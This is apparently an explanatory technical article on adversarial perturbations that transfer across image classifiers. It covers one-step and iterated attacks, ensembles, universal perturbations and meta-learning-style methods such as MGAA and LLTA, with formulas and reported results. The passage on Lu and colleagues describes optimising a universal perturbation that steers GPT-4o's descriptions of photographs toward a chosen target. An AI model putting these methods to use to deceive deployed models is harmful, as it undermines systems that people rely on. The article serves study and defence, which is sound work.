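# Adversarial perturbations optimised over many sampled tasks, and how far they transfer

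## Adversarial examples, transfer and meta-learning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject uses photographs and image classifiers, which are models that assign each photograph one label from a fixed list. The alteration is called a perturbation and is usually too faint for a person to notice.

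An attacker with a copy of one image classifier can alter a photograph until that classifier mislabels it, but other classifiers that labelled the original correctly will mostly still label the altered version correctly. For example, the attacker might use a copy of ResNet-50, a common network, and a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Each pixel is stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 (for red, green and blue), and this budget lets the attacker change each number by at most 8. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, ran an attack of this kind on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Nine models that had played no part in the attack still labelled 87.79% of the altered photographs correctly on average.

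An attacker seldom has a copy of the model that a company runs, so a perturbation that works only on one known network is a limited threat. It is also of limited use to people who want to protect their own pictures from models they know nothing about. One response is to optimise the perturbation over many randomly constructed situations, or tasks, in the hope that it will also work in situations not used in the optimisation. This idea draws on meta-learning, a branch of machine learning.

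### Computing a perturbation

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The training program computes a gradient to find which way to adjust them. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little.

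An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding number in the image increases. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $L(f(x+\delta), y)$ but changes no number in the image by more than the budget $\varepsilon$, a condition written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

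Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step answer:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every number in the image moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Because the cap applies to each pixel separately, moving an unimportant pixel less would not allow another to move more. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it further.

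Such small changes have a large effect because there are so many of them. In a model that only multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, the one-step perturbation shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though the budget is fixed. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If the weights are equal in size, it typically shifts the total by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is about 388 times smaller for a colour image 224 pixels square, with 150,528 inputs.

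Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation directly on networks whose output is made of linear pieces joined together, and found evidence against it. An image and its one-step adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network bent more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The formula still produces adversarial examples, but the bends are a reason to take smaller steps, since a gradient measured at the original image may point the wrong way once the image has moved.

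The iterated attack does this. It starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

for $T$ rounds. Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient is fresh in each round. The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for projection, which puts any number that has strayed outside the budget back at its edge. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that began at 120 may range from 112 to 128; if a step would carry it to 129, projection returns it to 128. An attacker who sets $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ can never overshoot, and projection then has nothing to do. Li and colleagues took 100 steps of 1/255 under a budget of 8/255, so there it mattered a good deal. Both formulas aim at any wrong label. For a particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label in place of $y$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for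 the chosen answer.

### Access, surrogates and targets

Both formulas use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The attacker might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data.

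Attackers who cannot inspect the model they want to fool, called the target or victim, often compute the perturbation on one they can inspect, called the surrogate or substitute, and then try it on the target. The perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a target that was not used in the optimisation. This approach requires no queries to the target, unlike black-box attacks that refine a perturbation by repeatedly submitting altered images.

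Adversarial perturbations transfer because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. According to NIST, Demontis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the target model's own vulnerability and the surrogate model's complexity.

Attacks called "black-box" in this literature often assume considerable knowledge about the target. Li and colleagues point out that, with few exceptions, recent transfer methods assume a surrogate trained on the same dataset as the target, and their own benchmark does too. By NIST's definitions, that is arguably grey-box access. The attacker in their benchmark does not know how the target resizes and crops its inputs. These steps alone raised the nine models' average accuracy on the altered photographs slightly, from 86.16% to 87.79%.

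### Overfitting to the surrogate

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples along with the general pattern, so it does well on those examples and badly on new ones. A perturbation can overfit its surrogate in the same way. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 images and measured the attack success rate, here the share of altered images that a model misclassifies. The budget was 16/255, twice that of the opening example.

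| Model tested | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception v3 (another convolutional network) | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT (a transformer, built on different principles) | 11.9% | 7.5% |

Iterating makes the attack almost perfect on the surrogate and worse on every other model in the table. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) had found the same pattern in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, their iterated attack succeeded on all the images against Inception v3 itself, but on only 16% to 23% of them against three other normally trained networks. They described the one-step attack as underfitting the surrogate and the iterated attack as overfitting it. Success on the other models gradually fell as they increased the number of iterations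 from one to ten. Across the twelve surrogate–target pairs they formed from four normally trained networks, iterating lowered transfer in ten and raised it slightly in two, both with Inception v3 as the target.

Dong and colleagues proposed treating the generation of an adversarial example as a kind of training. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares the adversarial example to the model's weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the unseen target models to the test data. If the analogy holds, techniques that help a model generalise should also help a perturbation transfer.

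Several standard techniques for training models also help perturbations transfer. One is momentum, which adds a running total of past gradients to each new one so that the direction changes less between steps. With it, Dong and colleagues raised the success rate of their Inception v3 perturbations on the related network Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. Another is to distort the training images at random so that a model cannot depend on their exact layout. Li and colleagues combined momentum with random noise, resizing, shifting and the removal of patches from the perturbation. With ResNet-50 still as the surrogate and 8/255 as the budget, they lowered the average accuracy of the nine other models from 87.79% to 35.70%. The weak transfer in the opening example was thus largely due to the plain iterated attack. Attacking several surrogates at once is the equivalent of using more training data,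 which is the more obvious remedy.

Larger perturbations may transfer better, which could explain part of this. Dong and colleagues note that steadier steps also produce a larger perturbation overall, because fewer pixels reverse direction and finish short of their limit. The one-step attack, which pushes almost every pixel to its limit, would benefit in the same way. In their experiments, success on an unseen model grew roughly linearly with the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so transfer rates at 16/255 and 8/255 are not directly comparable.

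Perturbations overfit to images as well as to models. In *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhao, Ram and colleagues (2020) took 1,000 sets of four small images and computed a single perturbation for each set, to be added unchanged to all four images. The success rate was 100% on those images but under 30% on other images from the same categories, with the same classifier.

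### Meta-learning

Ordinary machine learning trains a model on one problem. Meta-learning trains a model on many problems, called tasks, so that it can learn a new one from very little data. One task might be to tell five kinds of animal apart after seeing a single photograph of each, and the next might use five other kinds. The training program samples as many tasks as it needs from a task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$. Each task has support data, which the model adapts to, and query data, which are new examples from the same task used to measure how well the model adapted.

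*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses a toy problem to show why meta-learning differs from training on all tasks at once. Each task is a sine wave with a random height and a random horizontal shift, and the model must reconstruct the whole wave from ten points on it. The waves average to zero over all shifts, so a model trained on all the tasks at once learns little more than a flat line at zero. A meta-learned model also starts out close to that line, but from its initial weights, 32 small updates on the ten points are enough to produce the right wave.

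Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced the best-known algorithm, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. From starting weights $\theta$, it makes a trial update on the support data of a sampled task, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{support}}(\theta)$. It then measures the loss of $\theta'$ on the query data, changes the original $\theta$ in the direction that reduces this loss, and discards $\theta'$. Since $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$ through a gradient, the exact calculation takes a gradient of a gradient, which requires a lot of computation. A version that ignores this dependence requires less, and Finn and colleagues found that it did nearly as well on a standard image test.

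Reptile, the algorithm that Nichol and colleagues proposed, is simpler still. It samples a task, trains on it for $k$ steps to reach weights $\tilde\theta$, and moves the starting point part of the way there: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta(\tilde\theta - \theta)$, where $\eta$ is a fraction. It doesn't divide the data into support and query sets or compute the gradient of a gradient. With $k = 1$ it is equivalent to training on the average of the tasks, so it differs from ordinary training only when it takes several steps per task. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) credits Reptile with savings in time and memory but considers its theoretical basis weaker, and its results possibly a little worse in some settings. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), a study of people who run several accounts under different names, chose Reptile over MAML because it needs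 less computation.

### Learning the perturbation instead of the weights

In MAML and Reptile the thing learned is $\theta$, a model's starting weights. In the attacks that borrow from them it is $\delta$, the perturbation. Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, make the exchange almost symbol for symbol. Their program takes one batch of images as support data and makes a trial update of the perturbation,

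$$\delta' = \delta + \alpha\nabla_\delta L_{\text{support}}(\delta),$$

then measures the loss of $\delta'$ on a second batch and updates the original $\delta$ accordingly:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \beta\nabla_\delta L_{\text{query}}(\delta')\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the size of the lasting step. MAML's minus signs become plus signs because the attacker wants to increase the loss, and a projection keeps $\delta$ within its budget. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

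In this setting, a task is whatever the perturbation must work on, such as a sampled model, a set of images or a batch. It can even be a training run, in which case a model's weights change as part of the task.

It is open to question how far this counts as meta-learning. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who sample models as their tasks in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, write that their method is only inspired by the philosophy of meta-learning, since it trains no model and updates the adversarial example directly. A perturbation intended for an unknown target also differs in purpose from MAML's starting weights, which are meant to be trained further on each new task before the model gives its answers. Without the target's gradient, the perturbation's maker cannot adapt it, so it has to work as it stands. The learned perturbation in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations* is closer to MAML,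 because it receives one more gradient step on each new image before use.

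## How a perturbation tuned over many tasks differs from one tuned to a single model

A perturbation made for an unknown target must work without further adjustment, so its maker has to decide in advance which situations to prepare it for. The maker's loss on a task $\mathcal{T}$, written $\ell(\delta; \mathcal{T})$, is low when the perturbation $\delta$ does what the maker wants. If the maker wants any wrong label, this is the classifier's loss with the sign reversed, $-L(f(x+\delta), y)$, and if the maker wants a particular label, it is the classifier's loss for that label.

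An instance-specific perturbation solves a problem with one image $x$ and one model $f$ in it:

$$\delta_{\text{one}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\delta; x, f)$$

Here $\arg\min$ means the $\delta$ that makes the expression smallest. A perturbation tuned over many tasks solves

$$\delta_{\text{many}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\big[\ell(\delta;\mathcal{T})\big]$$

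where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks drawn from the task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$. That average usually runs over far too many tasks to compute, so the program draws a few at each step and uses the average of their gradients. The single-task problem is the special case in which $p(\mathcal{T})$ returns the same task every time.

### A worked example

In a simple example, scorers A and B each multiply two inputs by weights and add the results. A's weights are $(4, 1)$ and B's are $(-4, 1)$. An attacker wants to lower the score and can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, which replaces the per-pixel cap used so far. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, where $w$ is the pair of weights.

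An attacker who knows only A perturbs the input in the direction opposite to A's weights, with $\delta = -(4,1)/\sqrt{17} \approx (-0.97, -0.24)$. This lowers A's score by $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$ but raises B's by $15/\sqrt{17} \approx 3.64$, because most of the perturbation is in the first input, to which the two scorers give weights of opposite sign.

The average of A and B has weights $(0, 1)$, so an attacker who minimises it chooses $\delta = (0, -1)$. This lowers the score of both A and B by 1, along with that of every other scorer of the form $(c, 1)$, including those the attacker never saw. But it raises the score of the scorer $(2, -1)$ by 1, while the perturbation tuned to A alone lowers that score by 1.70. A broad perturbation can therefore do worse than a narrow one outside its task distribution.

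In this example, tuning the perturbation over many tasks reduces its effect on A from 4.12 to 1. Some loss is hard to avoid, since no shared $\delta$ can beat the best $\delta$ for a given task within the same budget. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They sought a single perturbation that would make the model describe any photograph as if it showed a chosen target picture. An attack counted as successful if a language model scored the similarity between GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture above 0.3. When the perturbation was optimised on two photographs, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases on those photographs and 9% on new ones. With twenty photographs, the figures were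 85.5% and 61.7%. An existing method that tunes a separate perturbation to each photograph reached 93% on the photographs it was tuned to and 3.3% on others.

For a linear scorer with weights $w$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$ whatever the input, so its effect depends only on the model. In a deep network, the gradient also varies from image to image, so a perturbation that works across models does not necessarily work across inputs.

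### Shared across inputs, or across models?

Several well-known kinds of perturbation fit the definition and are easy to confuse. One way to distinguish them is by whether the optimiser had to find one $\delta$ for many inputs, and whether it had to find one for many models.

**Universal perturbations** are shared across inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one $\delta$ that changes the label a classifier gives to most natural images. They required $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$ for at least a chosen share of images, instead of optimising an average loss. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current $\delta$ already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across the classifier's boundary, adds that change to $\delta$ and projects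 the result back into the budget. It makes repeated passes through the set until $\delta$ fools the chosen share of the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made one perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 images and a budget of 10/255. On 50,000 new images, each perturbation changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels from the classifier it was made on, and between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels from the other five. They therefore called the perturbations "doubly-universal" to some extent, but the universality across models was a by-product, because each optimisation used only one model.

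**Fixed ensembles** keep the image and vary the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took five ImageNet networks, held each one out in turn and attacked the other four together. For a chosen wrong label $y^*$ they minimised

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(y^* \mid x+\delta)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the label and the weights $\alpha_i$ are equal and sum to 1. Perturbations made on one network drew the chosen label from another in at most 4% of cases. Those made on four drew it from the fifth in 11% to 46%. The ensemble perturbations were larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 per pixel value against 23, but enlarging the single-network ones did not make their chosen labels transfer.

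This loss differs slightly from the expected loss in the definition, because it averages the networks' predictions before taking the logarithm. Suppose one network gives the wanted label a probability of 1 and the other three give it 0.001. The loss of the averaged prediction is about 1.4, whereas the average of the four losses is about 5.2. The ensemble loss can therefore be fairly low even when the perturbation fails to fool some of the networks. In the experiment, the four attacked networks gave the wanted label in 63% to 99% of cases. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) criticises earlier work for simply averaging outputs in this way. It links transfer to how flat the loss is around the solution and how close the solution lies to each model's own optimum.

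Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of their five networks at the same image were almost at right angles to one another. In the linear example, this would severely limit the attack. If $k$ scorers have weights of equal length at right angles, the best shared $\delta$ lowers each score by only $1/\sqrt{k}$ as much as a perturbation tuned to that scorer could. With four scorers, each score falls by half as much, and the score of a fifth scorer at right angles to all of them does not change. Yet when Liu and colleagues aimed at any wrong label, the held-out network labelled at most 6% of the altered images correctly. To explain this, they point to the boundaries between labels, which nearly coincided across the networks in the slice they plotted around one image. One image is weak evidence for that explanation, but the transfer itself is clear. The linear example is a better guide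 to how much less a shared perturbation affects each model than to how well it transfers between deep networks.

**Expectation over transformation** is the name that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave to a method that keeps both the image and the classifier fixed. Its tasks are random transformations $t$, such as rotating, rescaling or brightening the picture, and it maximises

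$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x+\delta))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[d(t(x+\delta), t(x))\big]$$

The distance $d$ approximates the difference a viewer would see, so the method penalises the size of the perturbation, with a weight $\lambda$. The definition above caps that size instead. Across 1,000 photographs with 1,000 fresh transformations each, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. The method also works on the texture of a solid object. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many angles.

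Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and that the method does not guarantee that the perturbation will work outside the chosen range. At the extreme, no perturbation can work if the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value. They also found in preliminary tests that universal perturbations, in which a single $\delta$ is optimised over many images, are not inherently robust to transformations such as rotation.

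Some perturbations are optimised over images and models together. Lu and colleagues seek the $\delta$ that minimises an objective averaged over all natural images and a family of unknown target models. They cannot inspect those targets, so they use several surrogate models and a small set of photographs instead. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also seek one perturbation for all images. Their surrogates are CLIP encoders, which are networks that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that a program can compare.

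| | One model | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| **One input** | Instance-specific perturbation; expectation over transformation | Fixed ensemble |
| **Many inputs** | Universal perturbation | Perturbations of Lu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues |

The table sorts perturbations by what they were optimised on, regardless of what they are later tried on. Its two questions don't cover every kind of task, since expectation over transformation shares the top left cell with the ordinary attack. The batch attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) also belongs in that cell, because each perturbation is tied to one of the attacker's images and one local model, while the batch around it varies.

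A fixed ensemble differs from a sampled one mainly in computing time. With a pool of 16 encoders, Huang and colleagues found that using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8. Their program favours the encoders that the current $\delta$ fools least, so the task distribution shifts during the run from the plain average towards the hardest cases. This helped a little. The perturbation cut the test encoders' accuracy by 69.2% of its original value, against 66.9% with random selection.

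### Cases that strain the definition

A perturbation can be optimised for one image over many models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) updates an altered image on one surrogate model at a time, using surrogates from five architectures, and tests the result on 31 target models. The procedure optimises $\delta$ for that image only, so the perturbation is not universal. It still fits the definition of a perturbation optimised over many tasks, because each surrogate model counts as a task.

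A universal perturbation can also be made on one model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a perturbation that stays the same across images and architectures, but all the gradients come from a single surrogate. The variety comes from the images and from random rotation, scaling, shifting, flipping and patches that hide part of the picture. This perturbation also fits the definition of one tuned over many tasks, although it is tuned to a single model. Readers therefore need to know what the tasks were, because tuning over images alone does not guarantee that a perturbation will work on other models.

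Ordinary transfer attacks make the distinction even less clear. Many of them randomly resize the image or add noise to it at each step, so strictly speaking every step is a new task. *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021) also randomly alters the surrogate's gradient calculation, which yields many variants of one model. The definition has no natural threshold that would exclude the milder versions, but in practice the methods vary in how much of the difference between the surrogate and an unknown target their sampled tasks represent.

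### Three procedures called meta-learning

Papers in this field use the word "meta-learning" for three different procedures.

**Averaging over sampled tasks** is the direct way to minimise the expected loss. The program draws $n$ tasks, averages their gradients at the current $\delta$, and takes a step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\delta;\mathcal{T}_i)\Big)$$

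where $\eta$ is the step size. Nguyen and Nguyen combine gradients from randomly built batches without any trial update, and call the result a meta-learning attack. Athalye and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also average over sampled tasks, but don't use the term.

**Testing a trial update on held-out tasks** puts MAML's support and query steps inside each iteration, with some tasks $S$ as the support and others $Q$ as the query. The program minimises

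$$\mathbb{E}_{S,Q}\big[\ell\big(\delta - \alpha\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\delta;S);\,Q\big)\big]$$

*Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, by Yuan and colleagues, and the method of Fang and colleagues are versions of this approach. The attacker makes the trial update only during optimisation, then uses the finished $\delta$ without adapting it.

**Learning a starting point** means choosing a $\delta_0$ that works well after further steps on each new task:

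$$\min_{\delta_0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\big[\ell\big(U_{\mathcal{T}}(\delta_0);\,\mathcal{T}\big)\big]$$

where $U_{\mathcal{T}}$ stands for those steps. This looks much like the held-out test, but here the attacker repeats the steps at the time of use. The extra step per image in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, by Yuan and colleagues, uses the target model's gradient and so requires white-box access. In the attack by Lu and colleagues, a task is a new target picture. The attacker adapts $\delta_0$ to it on the surrogates, which requires no access to the commercial model, and then adds the result unchanged to any photograph.

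In the linear example, held-out testing selects the same $\delta = (0,-1)$ as plain averaging. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so a trial update on a support scorer $w_S$ changes the score of a query scorer $w_Q$ by $-\alpha\, w_Q\cdot w_S$, whatever $\delta$ is. Any advantage of held-out testing on real networks must therefore come from curvature, meaning that the gradient changes with $\delta$.

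A learned starting point also makes no difference to the final result in the linear case. An attacker who can compute A's gradient and take enough steps lowers A's score by 4.12 from any start, so a good start only saves steps. Lu and colleagues argue that for deep networks, the final result depends heavily on the start when there are only a few photographs to optimise on, because the optimiser easily drifts towards features peculiar to those photographs.

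### Does plain averaging count?

Plain averaging can reasonably be called a form of meta-learning. *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (Gao and Sener, 2020) compares it with MAML for learning a model's starting weights. Setting the size of MAML's trial update to zero turns its objective into the plain average of the loss over tasks. *NoRML* (2019), a study of robot control, implements plain averaging this way.

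Gao and Sener prove, under standard assumptions about smoothness and noise, that weights learned by plain averaging reduce the further training a new task needs. In most of their eight simulated robot settings, averaging matched or beat MAML when both had the same amount of simulated experience. MAML's objective fits the purpose better but is harder to optimise. Averaging needs on the order of $1/\tau^4$ samples to bring the slope of its objective below a threshold $\tau$, while MAML needs on the order of $1/\tau^6$, so halving $\tau$ multiplies the samples by 16 for averaging and by 64 for MAML.

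The case against is that MAML's starting weights and a finished perturbation serve different purposes. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) makes the same distinction for robots trained across randomly varied simulations. It describes such training as in one sense a special form of meta-learning, but the complete procedures as fundamentally different. Gao and Sener similarly argue that plain averaging solves the meta-learning problem only if the thing learned is a starting point.

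A perturbation that is never updated again does not meet that condition. Averaging is the right objective for such a perturbation, but this is ordinary training on varied data, and the argument from MAML gives no reason to call it meta-learning. Usage of the term is inconsistent. Nguyen and Nguyen apply it to plain averaging, while Yuan and colleagues decline to use it for *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, which does more than average.

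The label is also a poor guide to how well a perturbation works. Huang and colleagues tested two ready-made universal perturbations from an earlier method, Meta-UAP, on nine CLIP encoders. The one made with a plain ensemble reduced accuracy by an average of 50.8% of its original value, compared with 46.6% for the one that added meta-learning to the ensemble. This is a single comparison, and neither perturbation was designed for these encoders. But on ordinary image classifiers, Yuan and colleagues found that adding a held-out test to an ensemble attack improved transfer in most of their comparisons.

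## Sampling models: holding one out inside each step

When the sampled tasks are models, each iteration makes a trial update to the perturbation using some of the models, then tests the result on a held-out model that stands in for the unknown target. Yuan and colleagues' *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (MGAA) draws these models from a pool of ten classifiers, while Fang and colleagues' *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (LLTA) uses altered versions of a single classifier.

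### The two procedures

Each iteration of MGAA starts from the current altered image $x_i$:

1. The program draws $n+1$ models at random from the pool. In most of the experiments, $n$ was 5.
2. In the support step, the program works on a copy of the image, $z_0 = x_i$. It takes $K$ steps that raise $J_s$, the joint loss of the first $n$ models: $z_{j+1} = z_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_s(z_j))$.
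3. In the query step, it computes the gradient of the last model's loss, $J_q$, at the point the copy has reached, and takes one more step: $z' = z_K + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_q(z_K))$.
4. It discards the $K$ trial steps and keeps only the last change: $x_{i+1} = x_i + (z' - z_K)$.

On ImageNet photographs, Yuan and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and forty iterations, with a trial step size of $\alpha = 1$ and a lasting step size of $\beta = 0.4$ on the 0-to-255 scale. With five trial steps, a pixel value could move by up to 5 during each iteration's trial, but the lasting step could move it by only 0.4. Forty lasting steps could therefore use the whole budget of 16. The program uses the trial steps only to choose where to measure the held-out model's gradient and leaves them out of the finished perturbation.

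LLTA is meant for an attacker with one surrogate. Its tasks combine a random change to the image with a random change to the gradient calculation. Half the time, LLTA resizes the image slightly and pads it with blank pixels. The gradient change relies on the structure of residual networks such as ResNet-50, where each block computes a correction $f(z)$ and adds it to its input $z$. Going backwards through a block multiplies the gradient by $1 + f'(z)$, where the 1 comes from adding $z$. LLTA uses $1 + \gamma f'(z)$ instead, with a separate decay factor $\gamma$ for each block. This changes only the backward calculation, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same.

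The program first searches for decay factors that make the gradient small, on the theory that this makes the surrogate behave more linearly and that linearity helps transfer. It then adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each factor to create as many variants of the surrogate as needed.

Each of LLTA's ten iterations uses 20 support tasks and 10 query tasks. Five times per iteration, LLTA averages the gradient over a random batch of support tasks, turns it into a trial perturbation that uses the full budget of 16/255, and then averages the gradient over the query tasks with that perturbation added. The update it keeps follows the sign of the sum of the support and query gradients, whereas MGAA's follows the query gradient alone. LLTA's query tasks also use the same weights as its support tasks, so they can only simulate a different model, while MGAA's query model has its own architecture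 and weights.

### What the held-out test rewards

Let $g_s$ and $g_q$ be the gradients of $J_s$ and $J_q$ at the current image $x$. A small change $d$ to the image raises a smooth loss by about the inner product of its gradient with $d$. Leaving out the sign function, a single trial step changes the image by $\alpha g_s$, so

$$J_q(x + \alpha g_s) \approx J_q(x) + \alpha\, g_s\cdot g_q.$$

The first term on the right is what an ordinary attack on the query model would maximise. The second is positive if a step that raises the support models' loss also raises the query model's, and negative if that step lowers the query model's loss. Maximising the sum therefore favours images at which the models' gradients point in similar directions. A direction that raises one model's loss only because of some quirk in its weights will usually not raise the other models' losses, so a direction that works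 on several models is more likely to work on another model of the same kind.

Yuan and colleagues call the second term the cosine similarity of the two gradients, but it is their inner product, which also depends on their lengths:

$$g_s\cdot g_q = \|g_s\|\,\|g_q\|\cos\theta.$$

If two gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, their inner product is 0.6. Doubling both lengths raises it to 2.4 without changing the angle. The inner-product term can therefore favour places where the loss is steep as well as places where the models agree. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* avoids this by dividing each gradient by its length, and shows, with some approximations, that the modified procedure increases the cosine.

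The second term affects the attack only through curvature. In the query step, the program uses the gradient of $J_q$ at the trial point, which is approximately

$$\nabla J_q(x + \alpha g_s) \approx g_q + \alpha H_q g_s.$$

The Hessian $H_q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J_q$, and describes how the gradient of $J_q$ changes as the image changes. The full gradient of the extra term is $\alpha(H_q g_s + H_s g_q)$, and the query step contains only the first of these two terms. But if the two models swap roles at random, the two terms are equal on average, so the loop climbs $J_q + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\, g_s\cdot g_q$ on average.

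The Hessian of a raw linear score is zero, so only $g_q$ remains. This is why held-out testing and plain averaging gave the same perturbation in the earlier linear example.

A curved loss changes this even if the classifier's scores are linear. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and the correct one leads by $m$. The usual loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the length of its gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.12 at a lead of 2. If a trial update on other models cuts the lead to 1, this factor rises to 0.27, and if the update extends the lead to 3, the factor falls to 0.05. LLTA averages the query gradients before taking the sign, so query tasks on which the support tasks' update cuts the lead would count for more. MGAA takes the sign of a single query model's gradient, which discards any change in length, so the trial update helps only where it changes the gradient's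 direction.

Yuan and colleagues tested their theory by measuring the cosine between finished perturbations and the gradients of three models outside the pool. The values were 0.113, 0.071 and 0.083 for MGAA, and −0.104, −0.070 and −0.084 for the same attack without the held-out step. The positive values fit the theory, but the negative ones are puzzling because the attack without the held-out step fooled all three models more than 96% of the time, which a perturbation that points against a model's gradient would not normally do.

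### How much transfer improved

Yuan and colleagues added their loop to three existing attacks: the momentum attack; DIM, which also resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient; and TI-DIM, which also blurs the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on exact positions. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The gains were largest in targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong label. The table shows average success on five models outside the pool.

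| Existing attack | Alone | With the held-out step |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 2.84% | 8.56% |
| DIM | 19.42% | 47.90% |
| TI-DIM | 23.86% | 38.18% |

The paper's introduction credits the gain of about 28.5 points to TI-DIM, but its results table shows that it belongs to DIM.

One of the five targets was an adversarially trained Inception v3, meaning it was trained partly on adversarial examples so that it resists them. The momentum attack never produced the chosen label on this model, with or without the held-out step, and the step raised DIM's success only from 0.8% to 3.5%. The published figures for TI-DIM show a fall from 39.6% to 37.3%, but the averages in the same row are correct only if the 39.6% is swapped with the 20.3% given for ResNet-101. In that case, the held-out step raised TI-DIM's success from 20.3% to 37.3%.

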